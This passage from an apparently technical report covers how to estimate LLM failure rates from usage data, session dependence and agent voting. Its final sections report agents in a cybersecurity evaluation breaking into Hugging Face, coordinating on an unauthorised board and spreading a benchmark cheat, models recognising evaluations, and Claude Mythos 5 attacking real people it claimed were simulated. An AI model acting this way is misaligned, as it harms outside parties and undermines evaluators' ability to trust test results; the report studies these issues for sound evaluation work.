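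Automatic classifiers sorted each message by topic and by what the user wanted. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, wanted the model to do something in 40%, and only expressed a view or a feeling in 11%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Gizmodo reported that about 80% of use fell under practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and National Review puts computer programming at 4.2%.

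OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers July 2024 to September 2026. The documentation defines a topic's share of all messages in a month, which is a usage weight.

Anthropic sorts conversations with Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio, a tool it designed to find patterns that nobody had listed in advance. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it uses embeddings to group similar answers, and Claude describes each group. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude's use, also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of what people do in each occupation.

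The table combines figures from the March 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) with OpenAI's latest data. Rijo (2026) reports the OpenAI data in two articles, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* and *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*.

| Service | Kind of use | Earlier share | Later share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Writing | 34% | 21% | July 2024 to September 2026 |
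| ChatGPT, consumer accounts | Work | 51.6% | 32.2% | Up to September 2026 |
| Claude.ai | Coursework | 19% | 12% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude.ai | Personal | 35% | 42% | November 2025 to February 2026 |
| Claude.ai | Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% | November 2025 to February 2026 |

Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and part of the rise in personal use to a wave of new, more casual users.

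Some apparent changes in use probably arise because OpenAI changed how it samples or sorts messages. The 2025 study classed 73% of use as unrelated to work, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, which leaves 27% for work. In OpenAI's newest series, the share for work falls for more than a year after that but still ends higher, at 32.2%. Coding help also falls, to 4.6%, yet the earlier study put it at 4.2%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the growth in information-seeking is smaller than in earlier data. An assessor who took the old weights from the study and the new ones from the current series would mistake these differences in measurement for a change in use.

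Weights also don't transfer between services. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, several times ChatGPT's share for coding. The two figures also use different units, because OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. If a tenth of conversations are about coding and have 20 messages each, while the others have five, coding accounts for 31% of messages. Each weight must use the same unit as the failure rate it multiplies.

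### Who can see the logs

A model's vendor has its users' conversations, and a business that builds a product on the model can log its own customers' requests. According to Anthropic, everyone else can either rely on vendors' published analyses, which often cover the questions vendors have instead of the ones outsiders have, or study public datasets, which contain more casual use.

In 2026 Anthropic tried a third option with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own questions and received aggregate results for about 250,000 conversations, but never saw the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic found the programme slow and expensive to run and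 hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

An outside assessor without such access can start from published usage shares, but has to allow wide ranges around them. It is better to work for one organisation that uses the model and ask it to log its requests. For a refund service, for example, a month of its own requests gives a better estimate of its weights than a billion ChatGPT messages.

### Sorting errors and missing uses

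Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists the tool's typical mistakes. About 3% of conversations don't clearly fit their group's description. Roughly 10% cover several topics but go into only one group, so a chat that moves from a recipe to a drug dose may count only as cooking. Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories instead to measure how common something is.

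Claude also answers questions that a conversation gives it no basis for answering. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude concludes that someone who wants book recommendations must dislike running. If Claude is required to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each, and the results will greatly exaggerate how often problems occur.

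A small classifier error rate has little effect on the measured share of a category with 28% of use. But if a dangerous category has 0.05% of use, and the classifier wrongly adds one in a thousand of all other conversations to it, its measured share triples. Such errors, like badly chosen strata, matter much less when the assessor draws the tests from the same sorted log.

Rare uses may not appear in usage data at all. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from one week, or about five, contained requests that violated the company's election policies. Even if Claude handled all five correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for such requests would be 45%. To protect privacy, Anthropic also omits from its published data any group below a minimum number of users or conversations, and it plans to raise that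 minimum substantially.

Business traffic is the largest gap in the public figures. OpenAI's consumer data exclude company accounts and Codex, its coding agent, and OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Anthropic's index does include traffic from the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. Some coding work was moving to the API, so the Claude.ai figures alone could give the false impression that people were losing interest in coding with Claude. Two kinds of automated API work, sales outreach and market trading, at least doubled their shares in three months.

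Usage logs can't include uses that only a later feature will make possible. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia use has grown to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages since OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. Suppose a new use made up that share of messages to a service whose failure probability had been 0.0227. Without tests, all of the new uses could fail, so the upper limit on the service's failure probability would be 0.922 × 0.0227 + 0.078, or about 0.099.

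### How far a change in use can move the result

Let the old weights be W and the new ones W′. If the failure rate in every category stays the same, the failure probability changes by

$$\lambda'-\lambda=\sum_i (W'_i-W_i)\,\lambda_i$$

Both sets of weights add up to one, so the share that some categories gain must equal the share that others lose. Call this share δ. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The growing categories add at most δ times the highest failure rate, and the shrinking ones take away at least δ times the lowest. Therefore

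$$|\lambda'-\lambda|\le\delta\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})$$

In the three-category example, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the failure rates 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2. If a tenth of all use moves from the safest category to the worst, the bound is 0.1 × 0.199, or 0.0199. The new failure probability is

$$0.6\times0.001+0.2\times0.01+0.2\times0.2=0.0426$$

which is exactly 0.0199 more than the original 0.0227. The change reaches the bound because all of the movement is from the lowest failure rate to the highest. If the same tenth had moved from the first category to the second, the failure probability would have risen by only 0.0009.

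On Claude.ai, seven percentage points of use moved from coursework to personal conversations in three months. If a model's failure rate is 0.02 on coursework and 0.03 on personal conversations, this shift raises its overall failure probability by 0.0007. If the rates are 0.001 and 0.2, the same shift raises that probability by 0.014. GPT-4o's average score was also sensitive to the mix of reading tasks, because two of the scores were far apart.

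Broad categories can hide changes in usage. Work made up 46% of Claude.ai conversations in both months, so an assessor with a single category for work would have measured no change, even though the tasks within it changed as coding moved to the API.

### From a log to a range of weights

An organisation with a new product may have only a short log. *More Agents, More Reliable?* uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, to turn such a log into ranges for the weights. An ordinary Dirichlet prior works like a set of imaginary requests, already sorted into categories, that the assessor adds to the real ones. With little data, that sorting affects the result and is hard to justify. The imprecise model fixes only the number of imaginary requests, s, and allows every way of sorting them. If m of the M logged requests belong to category k, the expected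 weight of that category lies between

$$\frac{m_k}{s+M}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{m_k+s}{s+M}$$

The lower limit is calculated with none of the imaginary requests in the category, and the upper limit with all of them in it. Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2.

For a log of 100 requests, with s equal to 2, the ranges are:

| Category | Requests | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 70 | 0.686 | 0.706 |
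| Middle | 20 | 0.196 | 0.216 |
| Worst | 10 | 0.098 | 0.118 |
| Not yet seen | 0 | 0 | 0.020 |

The limits can't all apply at once, because the weights must add up to one. Leaving aside the unseen category, the failure probability is lowest, at 0.0223, when both imaginary requests are in the safest category, and highest, at 0.0262, when both are in the worst. The last row covers the unseen category, which a simple count would give a weight of zero. If requests in that category could all fail, the upper limit on the failure probability rises to about 0.042.

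These ranges are too narrow for a cautious claim because they cover uncertainty about the prior but not chance variation in which 100 requests came in. If ten of the 100 requests fall in the worst category, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for that category's weight runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. An assessor can combine both kinds of uncertainty by taking the outermost 95% limits over all the allowed priors, which gives about 0.05 to 0.19. The paper's case study uses declared weights instead of estimates from a log, so it doesn't test the formula.

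The model also assumes that future requests will have the same mix as the logged ones. For a large vendor, a change in the mix can cause far more error than sampling does. In a sample of a million conversations, a share of 12% has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The coursework share fell by seven percentage points in three months, which is more than 200 times that standard error. An interval computed from such a log would be extremely narrow and would soon no longer contain the true share.

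### Changes in mix, tasks and model

A failure probability can go out of date because the mix of categories changes, because people bring different tasks within a category, or because the model changes. The total change splits into two sums:

$$\lambda'-\lambda=\sum_i (W'_i-W_i)\,\lambda_i+\sum_i W'_i\,(\lambda'_i-\lambda_i)$$

New weights correct only the first sum, which is the effect of the mix. The second sum contains every change in the failure rates, whether the tasks or the model caused it. If the worst category's failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the weights stay the same, the overall failure probability rises from 0.0227 to 0.0327, but the usage log does not show the increase.

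The mix of tasks within a category changes. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice grew from 5.5% to 9.0% of ChatGPT's work use in the United States in a year. An assessor with one weight for "work" would miss this. Finer categories only partly solve this, because the way people work with a model changes too. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compares blog posts and articles written in its chat products with ones written in Claude Code, its coding agent. The requests are similar, but the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds in the median chat. A failure rate measured in chats, where the user can correct each draft, may not apply to a session that runs unattended.

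A category's failure rate also depends on who its users are. The March edition compares people who had used Claude for at least six months with newer users. Within the same narrow tasks, the experienced users succeeded about three percentage points more often. If their share of a category falls from 60% to 40%, the category's failure rate rises by about 0.6 percentage points, even though every task is still classified the same way. The gap doesn't prove that experience helps, because Claude judged whether each conversation succeeded and people who got poor results may have stopped using it. But the predicted failure rate is the same whether experienced users improved with practice or were always better at these tasks.

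The model can change without any action by the user. Zhao, in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, counts the system prompt, decoding settings, retrieved documents and request routing as part of the assessed service, because changing any of them can alter the failure rate. Zhao cites a 2023 paper in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. Releases are still about that frequent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after about three months, and the replay study by Williams and colleagues covered four OpenAI releases in about seven months. Users also choose between models, so even a failure rate for one category can be an average over several models. Opus models, for example, serve 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chats.

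Reweighting can multiply a category's existing failure rate by a larger weight, but it doesn't work for a category that nobody has tested because, as Zhao points out, it can't replace missing observations.

### Detecting a change

Changes in the mix of requests are the easiest to detect, because nobody has to judge any answers. An assessor needs to sort about 850 new requests to have an 80% chance of noticing that a category has grown from 10% to 13% of use. Noticing that the category's failure rate has risen from 1% to 2% takes nearly 1,000 judged answers from that category alone, and as many from each other category of similar concern.

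The comparison has to allow for the day of the week and the time of year. In the June edition, about 35% of Claude conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. This swing is twice the shift between November and February, so comparing a Sunday with a Monday would raise a false alarm every week. Comparing whole weeks is safer but can hide short peaks. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If they normally make up 0.5% of use and the model gets a tenth of them wrong, they contribute 0.0005 to the failure probability on an ordinary day and 0.004 at the peak.

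To find out what has changed, an assessor can keep some old tasks from each category, along with the model's original answers:

- If the current judge gives different verdicts on the old answers, the judge has changed. This alters the measured failure rate even when the service and its users are the same.
- If the verdicts are stable but the model now does worse on the old tasks, the service has changed.
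- If it does as well as before on the old tasks but worse on a fresh sample from the same category, the tasks have changed.

Each comparison needs enough tasks to rule out chance. Frequent checks also need a stricter threshold, because a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

### When an assessment expires

The reliability claims that Zhao proposes expire on a set date, or earlier if a listed change occurs. Between full assessments, lighter monitoring would keep the usage data up to date. Zhao leaves the thresholds open, but the sensitivity bound supplies one for the mix of categories. If a service has a failure probability of λ and must stay below a limit L, the result can tolerate any shift in use up to

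$$\delta=\frac{L-\lambda}{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}}$$

With λ at 0.0227, a limit of 0.03 and the failure rates from the example, δ is 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points of use. Use on Claude.ai shifted by seven points in three months, and at that pace it could move by δ in about seven weeks. The assessor then has to measure the new weights and recompute λ. The result may well still be below the limit, because the bound assumes that all the movement was in the worst direction. A cautious claim should use the upper confidence limit for λ, which makes δ smaller.

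A change of model requires new tests, and no amount of usage data can replace them. An organisation that runs a downloaded model, or pays for a version the vendor has promised not to alter, can choose when its model changes, but a user of an ordinary chat service can't and may not learn of the change. New tools and features also require new tests, as does rapid growth in requests that fit no existing category.

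A fixed review date is needed because the tasks within a category can change while the usage weights and version number stay the same. Only a fresh sample of judged answers will reveal such changes.

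## Do separate test results predict long sessions and agents?

A fresh sample of judged answers gives a model's failure probability on its next task. To predict a ten-task session from that probability, an assessor has to assume that the tasks are independent. HIP-LLM makes this assumption when it raises the success rate to a power, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues limit it to tasks that each start in a new session. They write that long conversations and agents need a different kind of model.

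The weighted sum can still be correct when failures depend on each other. If 2% of replies in real sessions fail, a service will average two failures per hundred replies, whether the failures are scattered or clustered. Clustering changes the chance of a session with no failures, and it makes each test less informative. The weighted sum is wrong if the assessor measured the 2% in fresh sessions and the rate is different in long ones.

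### What carries over between tasks

A model that misreads a customer's budget in its first reply may use the wrong figure in the next five. If it has stored memory, it can use that figure again in next week's session. An agent with tools also changes its environment. If it enters a wrong date in a shared calendar, every other agent that consults the calendar will plan around that date. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on agent reliability, warns that interacting agents can produce bad results for the whole system even when each one behaves as intended. Testing one agent at a time can't reveal such failures.

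Even for a single agent, failure rates on separate steps are a poor predictor of success on the whole task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, all 50 succeed 61% of the time. The agent may do better because it can notice and correct mistakes, or worse because one mistake can make later steps fail.

*MemoryArena* (2026) tested agents on linked tasks spread over several sessions, such as planning a trip for a group. The pass rate of an agent that kept its full history fell from 0.48 to 0.29, 0.21, 0.18 and finally 0.15 as tasks depended on information from further back. Testing only the shortest distance would overstate success at the longest more than threefold. Agents still had low success rates when given the correct results of earlier subtasks, so forgetting wasn't the only cause.

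Memory can also improve results. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents kept one growing memory across a series of test tasks, and their advantage over agents without memory increased as the series went on. An average over such a series combines early and late performance, so it may not describe either accurately. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) argues that evaluations usually assume memory helps and don't measure the harm it can do. Its tests insert outdated, contradictory and irrelevant records at known rates.

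### HIP-LLM's memory experiment

To see how much memory could matter, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 BoolQ questions in one session and sent the entire history with each question. The history reached about 201 kilobytes after 299 questions. They used its size as a proxy for how strongly the answers depended on each other, and assumed the relationship was linear.

They then ran HIP-LLM with BoolQ success rates of 0.915 for independent questions and 0.940 and 0.945 for increasing amounts of retained history, keeping the other success rates the same. The estimates for BoolQ, reading and the whole model all rose smoothly, and the researchers conclude that dependence between questions mainly shifts the estimates in a controlled way.

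The size of the shift follows from the weights. BoolQ accounts for 48.3% of the reading category, which accounts for 85.1% of all use, so BoolQ's overall weight is about 0.41. Raising its success rate by 0.03 therefore raises the model's overall success rate by about 0.012, whatever caused the increase.

The experiment therefore tests sensitivity to a different average, not to dependence. HIP-LLM still treats the answers as independent in all three settings. It reports that dependence grows roughly linearly with the size of the history, but it uses that size to measure dependence, so the result is close to true by definition.

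The BoolQ result is also weak evidence about agents because the questions are about unrelated passages, so a wrong answer to one doesn't give the next a false premise. When an agent edits the wrong file, its later steps rest on a false premise. Both memory settings are also based on the assumption that history helps, but *MemoryArena*'s pass rates fell by more than two thirds.

### Agents that vote

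Failures can also depend on one another when several agents work on the same task. *More Agents, More Reliable?* combines HIP-LLM's estimates for each agent with the workflow's failure logic, which specifies the combinations of failures that make the whole system fail. Its case study is a system that looks up the hazard statements the European Chemicals Agency lists for a chemical. Three agents based on different models read the same saved web page, and the system keeps each statement that a majority of them report.

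The study counts the vote as failed if at least two agents fail or if the voting step itself does. With agent failure probabilities a, b and c, and a voting step that fails with probability v, the system's failure probability is

$$v+(1-v)(ab+ac+bc-2abc)$$

as long as the agents fail independently. The researchers submitted nine substances ten times to each agent. They assumed that 20% of real requests concern substances with one hazard statement and 80% concern substances with several, and set v at 0.001.

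| Configuration | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Failure probability | Chance of ten successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 | 0.69–0.995 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 | 0.26–0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | | | 0.0357–0.0620 | 0.53–0.70 |
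| Vote, estimated from voted results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120–0.0499 | 0.60–0.89 |

Voting protected the system against its weakest agent but didn't clearly beat GPT-5-mini alone, because the two weaker agents can outvote the best one. If the voting step failed on 5% of requests, the system's failure probability would be 0.083 to 0.108, hardly better than Gemini's.

These ranges are too narrow because the calculation treats ten runs on one substance as ten independent trials. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance, and Qwen's 30 came from three. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the range for the vote widened to 0.048–0.407 and the range for GPT-5-mini to 0.004–0.335, so the study can't establish which of the two is more reliable.

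Shared failures reduce the gain from voting. Suppose three agents each fail on 10% of tasks and the voting step is perfect. If the agents fail independently, a majority vote fails on 2.8% of tasks. If a quarter of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects all three, such as a misleading prompt, the vote fails on 4.1%. If half do, it fails on 5.8%.

The case study's calculation of shared failures covers only those that affect all three agents. Because the best agent hardly ever fails, raising the shared part from none to all of its failures moves the upper limit only from 0.062 to 0.072. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the two weaker agents tend to fail together. If Gemini failed only on requests where Qwen failed too, the vote would fail on about 10% of substances with several statements, or 8% of all requests.

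The test runs contained no such overlap, though about three cases in 70 would be expected if failures were independent. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so by chance they would have no failing substance in common 57% of the time. The agents also all read correct pages that the researchers had saved. In real use, an earlier agent finds the page, and if it picks the wrong one, all three agents will probably be wrong.

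### The whole session as one test

The simplest fix is to test entire sessions and count each as one success or failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) does this for agents. Each trial runs from the start of a task until the agent finishes or reaches a step limit, and a program then scores the resulting files, databases and browser state. The usual statistics apply whatever happens inside a session, as long as the sessions are independent.

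Suppose an assessor runs 100 sessions of ten tasks each, and 71 finish without a failure. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a failure-free session is about 0.61 to 0.80. The weighted sum still works if each weight is a category's share of sessions and the categories separate short sessions from long ones.

Testing whole sessions limits how many trials an assessor can run. Showing that fewer than one session in 1,000 fails takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure, and some agent sessions last for hours. OpenAI's replay study replayed single replies from a log, but an assessor can't replay whole sessions that way because people's later messages depend on the model's earlier answers. Whole sessions need real or simulated users, and the choice of simulated user can change the success rate, as it did in *Lost in Simulation*.

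Stored memory also makes sessions of the same user dependent on each other, so the independent unit is the user rather than the session. If agents for different users share a database, users aren't independent either.

### Hidden states

The other repair is to model how a session changes. A hidden Markov model assumes that the session is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly. Each state has its own success rate, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. If θ is the success rate in state s and A is the probability of moving from s to s′, the chance of n successes in a row starting from s is

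$$R_s(n)=\theta_s\sum_{s'}A_{ss'}\,R_{s'}(n-1),\qquad R_s(1)=\theta_s$$

For example, suppose a session's tasks succeed 98% of the time in a good state and 50% of the time in a bad one. Every session starts in the good state. After each task, a session in the good state moves to the bad one with probability 0.02, and a session in the bad state recovers with probability 0.18. The chance that the first two tasks both succeed is 0.98 × (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5), or about 0.951. Extending the same calculation to ten tasks gives the chance that all ten succeed.

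| Method | Success rate used | Chance of ten successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, tests in fresh sessions | 0.980 | 0.82 |
| Independence, average over ten-task sessions | 0.953 | 0.62 |
| Hidden states | 0.98 or 0.50 | 0.71 |

Fresh-session tests overestimate reliability because they never reach the bad state. The average over whole sessions includes that state but underestimates reliability, because it spreads the failures evenly when they cluster in a minority of sessions.

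To fit such a model, an assessor needs the result of every task, in order, from many complete sessions. In this example, 100 sessions would contain only about 17 changes from good to bad, and the assessor could not observe any of them directly. Counting failure-free sessions requires fewer assumptions, but the hidden-state model can predict results for sessions longer than those tested, if its assumptions hold.

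Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, extended HIP-LLM in this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 coding and reading tasks in long conversations, fitted models with one to four states to the first 70% of each conversation, and checked how well the fitted models predicted the rest. A one-state model, which assumes independence, was best for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reading. The researchers chose three states for Claude's reading and GPT-5.2's coding.

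The evidence for three states is very weak. For Claude's reading, the log score (the logarithm of the probability a model assigned to the actual results) was −72.215 with three states and −72.427 with one. The three-state model assigned those results only about 1.24 times the probability that the one-state model, which assumes independence, did. In a simulation with strong built-in dependence, the ratio was over a billion, though the simulated sequence was probably much longer.

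At least part of the extra width of the three-state model's intervals comes from having more states to estimate. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point to the wider intervals as a sign that assuming independence leads to overconfidence. But when they shuffled Claude's reading results into random order, which should remove any effect of one answer on the next, the interval widened from 0.218 to 0.228. In a simulation with independent results, the three-state interval was still nearly six times as wide as HIP-LLM's.

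Their rule for new sessions is also a problem because it makes all states equally likely at the start. The three states for Claude's reading have success rates of 0.950, 0.162 and 0.660, so a new session would begin with a success rate of about 0.59, far below the 0.89 they report for the next task.

The reliability model also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but real users react to the outputs they get. The researchers give the example of a coding session, where requests for new code lead to requests for debugging. If every failed piece of code leads to one debugging request, debugging makes up 17% of requests to a language model that fails on 20% of coding requests, and 29% for one that fails on 40%. The usage weights then depend on the language model, so an assessor can't carry them over from one to another.

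### Test runs that share information

Sessions can influence one another even when a tester has tried to keep them independent. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents were on the board, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment).

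Their results can't count as 1,200 independent trials. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 92. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 10. Nobody has published the correlation for this evaluation, and an assessor who believed the runs to be isolated would have had no reason to estimate it.

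The sample also doesn't represent agents that work alone. Greenblatt reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. Any success rate that includes such runs partly measures how far the cheat spread, and running more agents on the same board wouldn't correct that bias.

### Models that recognise tests

Even perfectly isolated tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

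If a model behaves differently in cases it treats as possible tests, the test sample may not represent real use, even if the runs are independent of one another. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of the cases it treats as possible tests and in 2% of the others. If it treats 96% of test cases as possible tests, the measured failure rate is 0.18%. If it treats only 5% of real cases that way, the failure rate in use is 1.9%, almost eleven times as high.

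An assessor could look only at the cases in which the model didn't mention suspecting a test, but about 40 of 1,000 would remain. Even with no failures among those 40, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 7%. Those cases might also be atypical, and a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

The figure of 96% doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice that Mythos 5.2 made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic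 disagree about whether newer models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they recognise the tests.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real targets as simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often argued, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

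Recognizing a test probably matters most for failures that a model is capable of avoiding, such as breaking a rule. A model that can't solve an equation will fail whether or not it recognizes the test. For short chats, replaying real conversations largely solves the problem, since GPT-5.2 identified replayed conversations as tests no more often than it did real traffic. An agent's task is harder to disguise, because the tester has to supply working websites, files and people who reply, and the model has hours to detect something artificial.
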